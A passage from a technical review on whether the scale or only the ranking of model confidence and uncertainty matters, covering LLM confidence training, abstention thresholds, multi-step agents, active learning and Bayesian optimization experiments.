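On mathematics, most of the confidence rewards improved both ranking and scale. On GPQA, they improved the scale every time but the ranking only sometimes. CALIBER cut the smaller model's ECE from 0.419 to 0.093 while its AUROC stayed at 0.58. The larger model improved at both. (GPQA has only 198 questions, so small differences in AUROC mean little, and the researchers chose when to stop each training run using the same mathematics questions that they report.)

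On mathematics, CoCA gave the larger model an excellent ECE but an AUROC near 0.5, the pattern that nearly constant confidence produces. This probably happens because training compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces whatever earned more reward. If every attempt starts with the same confidence and is compared with the same average, all get the same reward for it, and the model gets no signal for improving its confidence. Finlay and colleagues saw early confidence collapse to a few values in this way, so CALIBER first trains that confidence alone.

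*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), which introduced DCPO, points out that ECE can also fall simply because accuracy rises, without any change in stated confidence. For example, a model that always states 100% confidence halves its ECE when it halves its error rate.

### Does a scale carry over to another task?

A temperature correction often carries over only partly from one data source to another. *Zuse* (2026), a study of a decision model for European languages, fitted one temperature to its largest model, which reduced the calibration error on only 7 of 11 data sources. The best temperature for each source ranged from about 0.25 to 2.5, so the model's confidence had to be much higher on some sources and much lower on others. Changing the language mattered far less than changing the task.

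Difficulty explains part of this. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections fitted on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved calibration on the harder GSMHard, while corrections fitted on GSMHard generally made calibration worse on GSM8K. For example, a model might state 95% confidence in every answer but be right on 85% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones. A correction fitted on the easy problems would lower 95% to 85%, reducing the gap between confidence and accuracy on the hard problems from 45 points to 35. A correction fitted on the hard problems would lower 95% to 50%, increasing the gap on the easy problems from 10 points to 35.

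In some studies, a correction fitted on one dataset also improved calibration on others. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted Platt scaling on each of three datasets in turn, and each fit improved calibration on all three. Semantic uncertainty transferred best. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), corrections learned on one set of questions lowered ECE on others by an average of 13.9 percentage points but raised AUROC by only 0.24 points. A correction learned on other data can therefore be better than none when the original scores are badly wrong, though it does little to improve the ranking.

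Even a change in formatting can worsen calibration. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), converting text to capital letters raised a model's calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on the original text reduced the error to 0.169, while one fitted on the capitalised text reduced it to 0.116, so the first achieved 63% of the second's improvement. For a fine-tuned version of the model, the figure was only 38%.

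Prediction intervals can lose their guaranteed coverage on new data even when predictions remain good on average. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) used language models to judge chatbots' answers and estimate the chatbots' ratings. The conversion from judges' scores to ratings worked almost as well on a new collection of conversations as on the original one. But intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values contained only 71.2% when their widths were set on the original collection. Recomputing the widths with human ratings from the new collection raised coverage to 94.0%.

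### Passing questions to a stronger model

Suppose a company can afford to send 10% of questions to a larger, more expensive model. If it sends the ones with the lowest confidence scores, only the order of the scores matters, as with any fixed review budget. Ties are a bigger problem than a wrong scale, because a model that gives most questions the same percentage can't identify the tenth it is most likely to get wrong.

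Even a perfect ranking of the smaller model's errors may select the wrong questions to send to the larger model, because the benefit depends on how much the larger model would improve on them. Suppose the smaller model is right on 30% of one group of questions and 50% of another, while the larger model is right on 35% and 90%. The ranking would favor the first group, but sending the second raises accuracy by 40 points instead of 5. Choosing correctly requires estimates of both models' accuracy on a common scale. A company that pays per question instead of having a fixed budget also needs that scale to judge whether the improvement is worth the price.

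### Answering only above a stated confidence

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests for language models tell the model a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. The threshold can differ from one test to the next, so the model has to compare its confidence with a number it was given, and a ranking is not enough.

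At t = 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is right 63% of the time but states 100% for every question, as the ordinarily trained HotpotQA model seems to have done, would answer them all and lose 0.48 points per question. Correcting the scale so that it stated 63% for every question would prevent this loss, because it would never answer and would score 0. To gain points, it would also have to rank the questions. If it could divide them into halves with accuracies of 90% and 36%, it would answer only the first half and gain 0.30 points per question.

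When a decision needs only one fixed error rate, labelled answers can again be used to set the threshold, without correct percentages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measures the largest share of questions a model can answer in an African language without exceeding its error rate in English. That share depends only on the order of the confidence scores, but a threshold may not keep the same error rate under new conditions. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, a threshold was chosen to accept 90% of answers about clean images, and 98% of the answers accepted from a small model were right. Under strong glare, the same threshold accepted 65% of answers, and only 82% of those were right. A larger model accepted 44%, all of them right.

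### Agents that work in many steps

An agent that completes a task in steps often needs every step to succeed. If ten independent steps are each estimated to have a 95% chance of success, the estimated chance of finishing is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If the true chance per step is 90%, the true chance of finishing is only 35%, so an error of 5 points per step becomes an error of 25 points for the task.

An agent can rank individual steps correctly and still rank whole plans incorrectly. A plan with two steps that are each 90% likely to succeed works 81% of the time, and one with three steps at 94% each works 83% of the time. If the agent underestimates every step by 5 percentage points, it still ranks the steps correctly, but it estimates the plans' chances at 72% and 70% and picks the worse plan.

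Correct percentages for each step don't determine the chance that an agent completes the whole task. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed can be as high as 95%, if the steps fail only together (because of a single misunderstanding, for example), or as low as 50%, if no two steps fail in the same attempt. The agent also needs to know how the failures are related, as the hospital planner did for admissions.

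Damani and colleagues found that a model's confidences can be inconsistent even for a single question. They sampled several answers, at most one of which could be right, so the confidences in the different answers should have added up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA the total was close to 100% after RLCR, but it was often higher on unfamiliar datasets.

An agent trained on finished tasks can estimate the success of a whole task directly instead of multiplying the estimates for each step. CALIBER's two confidences suggest how this could work, since the first estimates whether an attempt will succeed and the second whether it did. On unfamiliar questions, the 7B model's second confidence was 5.0 points higher than the first when the answer was right and 3.6 points lower when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction but small, and the tests covered single questions rather than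 long tasks.

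## Whether scale matters when uncertainty decides what to try next

A model's uncertainty can also be used to decide which data to collect next, such as which scans a doctor should label or which alloy a laboratory should make. If the aim is a better model, labels are most useful where the model's predictions are most uncertain, so a ranking is enough. If the aim is to find the best alloy, the search has to weigh each candidate's uncertainty against its predicted quality, so the size of the uncertainty can change which alloy is chosen. In experiments, though, such searches have worked despite large errors in the scale of the uncertainty.

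### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, a model starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. The usual method, uncertainty sampling, scores every unlabelled example by uncertainty, obtains a label for the highest-scoring one, retrains the model and repeats until the labelling budget runs out. Only the order of the scores matters, as with a fixed review budget.

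*Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier, 2019) lists three common uncertainty scores: the entropy of the predicted probabilities, one minus the largest probability, and the gap between the two largest. All three rank examples in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three. For example, probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1% are more uncertain than 40%, 30% and 30% by the gap, but less uncertain by the other two scores.

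The kind of uncertainty matters more than the formula. An example can have a 50% prediction because the outcome is noisy, in which case another label from the same region teaches the model little. Nguyen and colleagues therefore rank by epistemic uncertainty. For an input x, let h be the probability that a candidate model gives to the positive class, and let r(h) be that model's likelihood on the training data divided by the best model's. Then

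support for positive = the largest value of min(r(h), 2h − 1) over all candidate models

support for negative = the largest value of min(r(h), 1 − 2h) over all candidate models.

Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two supports, and aleatoric uncertainty is one minus the larger. With no data nearby, both classes have full support, so epistemic uncertainty is 1. When the nearby labels split evenly, the prediction is always 50%, but the two uncertainties change as labels accumulate:

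| Labelled examples nearby | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 positive, 1 negative | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 10 positive, 10 negative | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 100 positive, 100 negative | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Entropy is at its maximum in all three rows, so it can't tell a learner that the last region has little left to teach.

The researchers tested the idea on eight two-class datasets with 197 to 1,372 cases. For Parzen window classifiers, which predict from the labelled examples within a fixed distance, ranking by epistemic uncertainty gave the best accuracy and ranking by aleatoric uncertainty the worst. Standard uncertainty sampling and random choice fell in between. The gains from epistemic over standard sampling were small but fairly consistent, and decision trees gave similar results. For logistic regression, the two methods did about equally well. The researchers attribute this to the linear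 model's strong assumptions, which soon eliminate its epistemic uncertainty.

### When active learning needs more than an order

A scale error can still make the ranking wrong if a model calculates epistemic variance by subtracting the noise variance from the total. Suppose two inputs have total variances of 5 and 4, of which noise accounts for 4 and 1. Their epistemic variances are 1 and 3, so the second input should rank first. If the model underestimates both noise variances by the same factor of more than three, it ranks the first input higher.

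Scale also matters for deciding when to stop. Suppose a laboratory repeats a measurement until its model reports that the standard deviation of the estimate has fallen to 0.1. The true standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of measurements, so if the model reports half the true value, the laboratory stops after a quarter of the measurements it needs. This error doesn't arise if the laboratory fixes the number of measurements in advance.

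Picking several examples to label at once requires knowing how much labelling one would reduce uncertainty about the others. Suppose we can label two of three inputs, whose epistemic variances are 1, 0.95 and 0.6. The first two are near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.95, the third is unrelated, and labels have a noise variance of 0.2. Labelling the first input would cut the second's variance to 0.24, so the third should be the other pick. Now suppose the model's epistemic variances are all ten times too small, which leaves their ranking correct, while its noise variance is right. Each label then appears to be mostly noise, and labelling the first input appears to cut the second's variance only from 0.095 to 0.066. That is still above the third's 0.06, so the second is picked instead.

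Some learners sample examples at random in proportion to their uncertainty, as in active testing. Multiplying every uncertainty by the same constant doesn't change the sampling probabilities, but the ratios between uncertainties have to be right. Two inputs with standard deviations of 1 and 3 should be sampled 25% and 75% of the time, but if the model outputs variances instead, those rates become 10% and 90%.

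### Bayesian optimization and three ways to choose

Bayesian optimization looks for the input with the best outcome when each test takes a lot of time or money. Engineers use it, for example, to choose a neural network's settings, where each test means training the network from scratch. The method fits a surrogate model to the results so far. An acquisition function uses the surrogate's predictions and uncertainties to score each candidate. The search tests the candidate with the highest score, updates the surrogate and repeats. Regret is the gap between the best result found and the true optimum.

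Let μ(x) be the predicted value of candidate x, where higher is better, and σ(x) its standard deviation. The upper confidence bound adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x).

The weight β sets how much the search explores. Expected improvement is the average amount by which the candidate would beat the best value so far, f*, counting a failure to beat it as zero. With Φ and φ the cumulative distribution and density of a standard normal variable,

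EI(x) = (μ(x) − f*) Φ(Z) + σ(x) φ(Z), where Z = (μ(x) − f*)/σ(x).

Thompson sampling draws one complete function f̃ at random from those the surrogate considers plausible and tests the candidate that is best under it:

next x = the x that maximizes f̃(x).

An uncertain candidate sometimes gets a high value in the draw, so the search occasionally tries it.

### Does the order settle the choice?

Azizi and colleagues argue that many acquisition functions, including the upper confidence bound, depend more on relative than on absolute uncertainty. They reason that adding the same constant to every prediction doesn't change which one is best, so uniform uncertainty gives no reason to explore. This shows that the uncertainty must vary across predictions, but it doesn't show that ranking the uncertainties correctly is enough.

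Suppose two candidates have predicted values of 1.0 and 0.8 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. With β = 2, their upper confidence bounds are 1.2 and 1.4, so the search tests the second. Multiplying both standard deviations by c changes the bounds to 1.0 + 0.2c and 0.8 + 0.6c. When c is below one half, the search tests the first candidate instead, although the second is still the more uncertain for any positive c.

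The table compares the three rules, taking 1.0 as the best value so far and treating the two predictions as independent.

| Rule | Standard deviations 0.1 and 0.3 | Both multiplied by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound, β = 2 | 1.20 and 1.40: tests the second | 1.08 and 1.04: tests the first |
| Expected improvement | 0.040 and 0.045: tests the second | 0.016 and 0.002: tests the first |
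| Thompson sampling | Tests the second 26% of the time | Tests the second 6% of the time |

Expected improvement is the most sensitive to scale here, since its choice changes once the standard deviations are about 10% too small. Thompson sampling gradually changes how often it explores as the scale changes.

For the upper confidence bound, a constant scale error is easy to correct because β × cσ(x) equals (βc) × σ(x). If every standard deviation is a quarter of its proper size, raising β from 2 to 8 restores the bounds of 1.2 and 1.4. In this sense Azizi and colleagues are right, provided that relative uncertainty includes the ratios between standard deviations. If the model gave standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.11 instead of 0.1 and 0.3, their order would still be correct, but the second candidate would win only if β were above 20, which would distort every other comparison in the search.

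Another common rule, probability of improvement, scores each candidate by its chance of exceeding a target t, which is Φ((μ(x) − t)/σ(x)). Multiplying every standard deviation by the same constant changes these chances but not their order, so the rule picks the same candidate without any adjustment.

Tuning β requires trial runs, and each run of a real search takes substantial resources. A search can instead adjust the scaling factor c, which Heiss and colleagues leave to the user, by increasing it to widen the bounds whenever the search selects an input it has already tested. Suppose a function has no noise and the best tested value is 1.0. An untested input has a predicted value of 0.8 and should have a standard deviation of 0.3, but the model's estimate is 0.03. With β = 2, the input's upper bound is 0.86, so the search would retest the best input and gain no new information. Doubling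 c raises the bound to 0.92, and doubling it again raises the bound to 1.04, which is above 1.0, so the search tests the new input.

This rule uses only relative uncertainty and needs no extra labels. But it can only widen bounds that are too narrow, because bounds that are too wide don't cause repeated measurements. It also suits noiseless functions best, since repeating a noisy measurement can be worthwhile.

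### A thousand searches per model

Experiments are needed to show how much a wrong scale harms real searches. In *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023) compared four kinds of surrogate: Gaussian processes, deep ensembles, random forests and simple Bayesian neural networks. They drew ten problems from standard test functions for each number of inputs from one to ten, and ran each problem ten times, for a total of 1,000 searches per model. Each search began with ten random points and added 90 more chosen by expected improvement.

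The calibration error is the average of (C(p) − p)² over 20 levels of p, where C(p) is the share of outcomes that fell below the model's stated quantile at level p. Across all models, this error had a correlation of 0.28 with the final regret, so worse calibration tended to go with worse searches. Within each kind of model, the association mostly vanished, and for the Bayesian neural network it was negative.

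| Surrogate | Correlation of calibration error with regret | Calibration error after search: original / recalibrated | Final regret: original / recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.02 | 0.017 / 0.012 | 0.0013 / 0.0012 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.07 | 0.024 / 0.017 | 0.0022 / 0.0038 |
| Random forest | −0.04 | 0.039 / 0.014 | 0.0316 / 0.0396 |
| Bayesian neural network | −0.23 | 0.119 / 0.078 | 0.5614 / 0.5858 |

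The correlations use the error of models trained on 100 random points, while the other columns describe models trained on the points the search chose. The Bayesian neural network was the worst calibrated and the worst at searching, with a higher regret than picking points at random (0.30), so it probably accounts for much of the overall correlation.

Recalibration lowered every model's calibration error, but it didn't improve the searches in general. Regret rose slightly for three of the four models, although it varied so much between runs that these small differences mean little.

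Foldager and colleagues then changed the scale by multiplying every standard deviation by a constant between 0.01 and 100 throughout the search. All the models were best calibrated with a factor above 1, so they had been somewhat overconfident. The Gaussian processes and deep ensembles still searched best with their original uncertainties, and moderate changes made the search only slightly worse. Regret rose sharply only once the calibration error passed about 0.08.

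That threshold of 0.08 is more lenient than it looks. Suppose a model's predictions are too high as often as too low, but its standard deviations shrink to almost nothing. Half of all outcomes then fall below every stated quantile, and the average of (0.5 − p)² over quantile levels p from 0 to 1 is 1/12, or about 0.083. Standard deviations that grow without limit give the same value. So for unbiased predictions, an error of scale alone reaches 0.08 only when the standard deviations are far too small or far too large.

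Calibration error also does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, yet at the same error, overconfident models had lower regret than underconfident ones. The formula for expected improvement suggests why. When the standard deviations are very large, the score is close to 0.4σ(x), so the search tests the most uncertain candidate, however poor its prediction. When they are tiny and no prediction beats the best value so far, the search tests the candidate whose predicted shortfall from that value is smallest relative to its standard deviation, so the choice still depends on both the predictions and the relative uncertainties.

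### The case for calibrating during the search

In *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization*, Deshpande and Kuleshov (2023) argue, by contrast, that overconfident surrogates stop exploring too early and that calibration matters much more than narrow intervals. Their method recalibrates the surrogate after every test, without requiring extra tests. It leaves out each past result in turn, refits the surrogate to the rest, records its forecast for the missing result, and fits a correction to all these forecasts.

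The clearest example is a search for the minimum of the Forrester function, which has a single input. The three starting points miss the region of the lowest value. With an overconfident Gaussian process, the search gets stuck in a shallower dip near 0.2. Recalibration widens the intervals, which were too narrow, and the search soon reaches the right region. Over five repetitions, the average lowest value found was −4.98 with recalibration and −0.99 without it. Recalibration also helped on two harder functions. When tuning an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the recalibrated search reached a lower error in about half as many steps, but there was no gain on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

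The evidence is thin because each result comes from only five repetitions. If two methods were equally good, there would still be a 19% chance that a given one would win at least four of the five. A different remedy, transforming the outcomes before fitting the model, did even better on the Forrester function, with an average lowest value of −6.02.

The theory behind the method also supports a weaker claim. Deshpande and Kuleshov prove that if a model's quantiles are calibrated and a payoff always rises or always falls with the outcome, the model's forecast of that payoff is right on average over the inputs. But a search has to compare individual candidates, and a model can be right on average, as Model B is, without distinguishing between them.

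The general recalibration method passes every predicted cumulative probability through the same increasing map. For normal predictions, the recalibrated upper confidence bound is the original one with a different β, so recalibration amounts to tuning that weight automatically. With probability of improvement, a strictly increasing map can't change which candidate ranks first. Yet in six of the researchers' seven additional tests with that rule, the recalibrated search did better in at least three of five runs. Those gains must come either from chance or from corrections that differed between candidates, which the researchers' version allows by adjusting the standard deviations.

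### Are the samples too small to recalibrate?

Foldager and colleagues suggest that a search has too few results to measure calibration reliably. With N independent results, the share that falls below a perfectly calibrated model's quantile p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), or 13 percentage points for p = 80% and ten results. Such a model's measured calibration error averages about 1/(6N). With ten results that is 0.017, the same as the Gaussian process's actual error after 100 results. Recalibration may therefore correct errors that don't exist. Making the estimate ten times more precise takes 100 times as many results. These calculations also assume independent results, which a search doesn't produce.

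This explanation fits one of their experiments well. When they tuned a network that recognizes handwritten digits, recalibration made calibration worse on new data for both the Gaussian process (from 0.019 to 0.041) and the deep ensemble (from 0.052 to 0.064). It fits the 1,000-run experiment less well, because recalibration improved calibration there but didn't improve the searches.

Small samples also don't explain where Deshpande and Kuleshov found their gains. On the Forrester function, the recalibrated search won four of five runs when it started from three or four points, but only two of five when it started from seven or ten. If small samples were the main obstacle, recalibration should have helped more with more starting points. A likelier explanation is that when there are many starting points, one usually lands near the optimum, so even an overconfident search finds it. Foldager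 and colleagues always started from ten points, where Deshpande and Kuleshov's advantage had disappeared. Much of the disagreement between the two teams may therefore come from the number of starting points.

Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret*, answer the objection about independence. Their method processes results one at a time and guarantees long-run calibration for any sequence, even one that an opponent chooses. It also guarantees that the CRPS is at most slightly worse than the original model's in the long run. They report faster searches and better optima. But the calibration guarantee is weak for short searches, because the remaining calibration error is of order 1/(ε√T) for a tolerance ε and T results. With ε = 0.1 and 100 results, that is about 1, the largest value the error can take.

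### Tempering an overconfident surrogate

A search concentrates its tests near the best result so far, which can make the surrogate overconfident in the region that determines the next test. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, January 2026) proposes giving each result less weight in the surrogate by raising the likelihood of the data to a power α between 0 and 1. For a Gaussian process with normal noise, this is the same as dividing the noise variance by α.

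Tempering changes the predictions and the ratios between the uncertainties as well as their scale. Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and a single test at one input gives a result of 1. Without tempering, the model predicts 0.91 at that input with a standard deviation of 0.30, while a distant untested input has a standard deviation of 1. With α = 0.1, the prediction at the tested input drops to 0.5 and its standard deviation rises to 0.71, but the standard deviation at the distant input stays at 1.

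Li and Luo reset α after every test by comparing past errors with the uncertainty the model had stated:

α = √[(average stated variance + noise variance) / (average stated variance + average squared error)],

with a maximum of 1. If the stated variance and the noise variance are both 0.5 and the average squared error is 3.5, α is 0.5. This rule leans towards caution. A calibrated model with the same variances would have an average squared error of 1, and the formula would still give it an α of 0.82. The tempering fades only as the stated variance shrinks.

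On 61 test problems with strong normal noise, expected improvement had lower regret with tempering on 39 and without it on 17, and the rest were ties. When the noise was stronger near the optimum, tempering did better on 36 problems and worse on 18. With heavy-tailed noise, it did better on 28 and worse on 31. The results for probability of improvement were mixed, ranging from better on 35 and worse on 25 to better on 25 and worse on 33.

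The researchers also simulated a search for the most magnetic alloy of iron, gallium and palladium, based on 278 real measurements. After 30 steps, expected improvement reached an average signal of 7.26 volts with tempering and 6.21 without it. Tempering lowered the result for two rules that already explore more. The average fell from 7.44 to 6.77 for a rule that gives extra weight to large improvements, and from 6.54 to 6.11 for one that seeks information about the maximum. Extra uncertainty therefore helps when a search explores too little, which is also when Deshpande and Kuleshov's recalibration succeeded.

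### Well-calibrated models that searched badly

*Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Errington and colleagues, July 2026) seems at first to count against calibration altogether. It studies searches that combine many approximate tests, which take few resources, with a few accurate tests that take more. It compares four Gaussian process methods with eleven transfer-learning models, which learn from the approximate results and then correct themselves with the accurate ones. Each model ran 20 searches on each of nine tasks.

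On all nine tasks, models with a higher calibration error tended to have lower regret. The correlation ranged from −0.08 for solar-cell molecules to −0.88 for covalent organic frameworks, porous crystals that can separate xenon from krypton. The Gaussian processes had the best calibration but performed worst on the four tasks that described molecules or frameworks by numerical features. For the covalent organic frameworks, the standard Gaussian process had a regret of 6.55, compared with 0.41 for the best transfer-learning model. On a smooth function with two inputs, the same Gaussian process did best, with a regret of 0.07 compared with 0.43.

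These correlations can't show that calibration is useless, because calibration couldn't affect the transfer-learning searches in the main comparison. Those searches tested whichever candidate had the best predicted value, regardless of uncertainty. The comparison therefore mainly shows that good predictions matter more than good uncertainties. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by running the Gaussian process search without uncertainty too. Its regret on the porous crystals hardly changed, from 6.60 to 6.71.

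A transfer-learning model's regret on the same task rose from 0.88 to 6.13 when it explored by expected improvement. Poor scale may be part of the reason. The researchers standardized the outcomes to a variance of 1 and also fixed the noise variance in the uncertainty formula at 1, so the predicted standard deviation could never fall below that of the outcomes, however accurate the predictions became. This makes any accurate model severely underconfident, and underconfidence did more harm than overconfidence in the experiments by Foldager and colleagues.

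The acquisition function also mattered. Lee and colleagues tried five that use uncertainty. On the porous crystals, picking the candidate with the best prediction beat all five for ten of the eleven transfer-learning models. On two other tasks, about how molecules dissolve in water and how they respond to electric fields, all eleven models did better with Thompson sampling, using the same kind of uncertainty, than with picking the best prediction.
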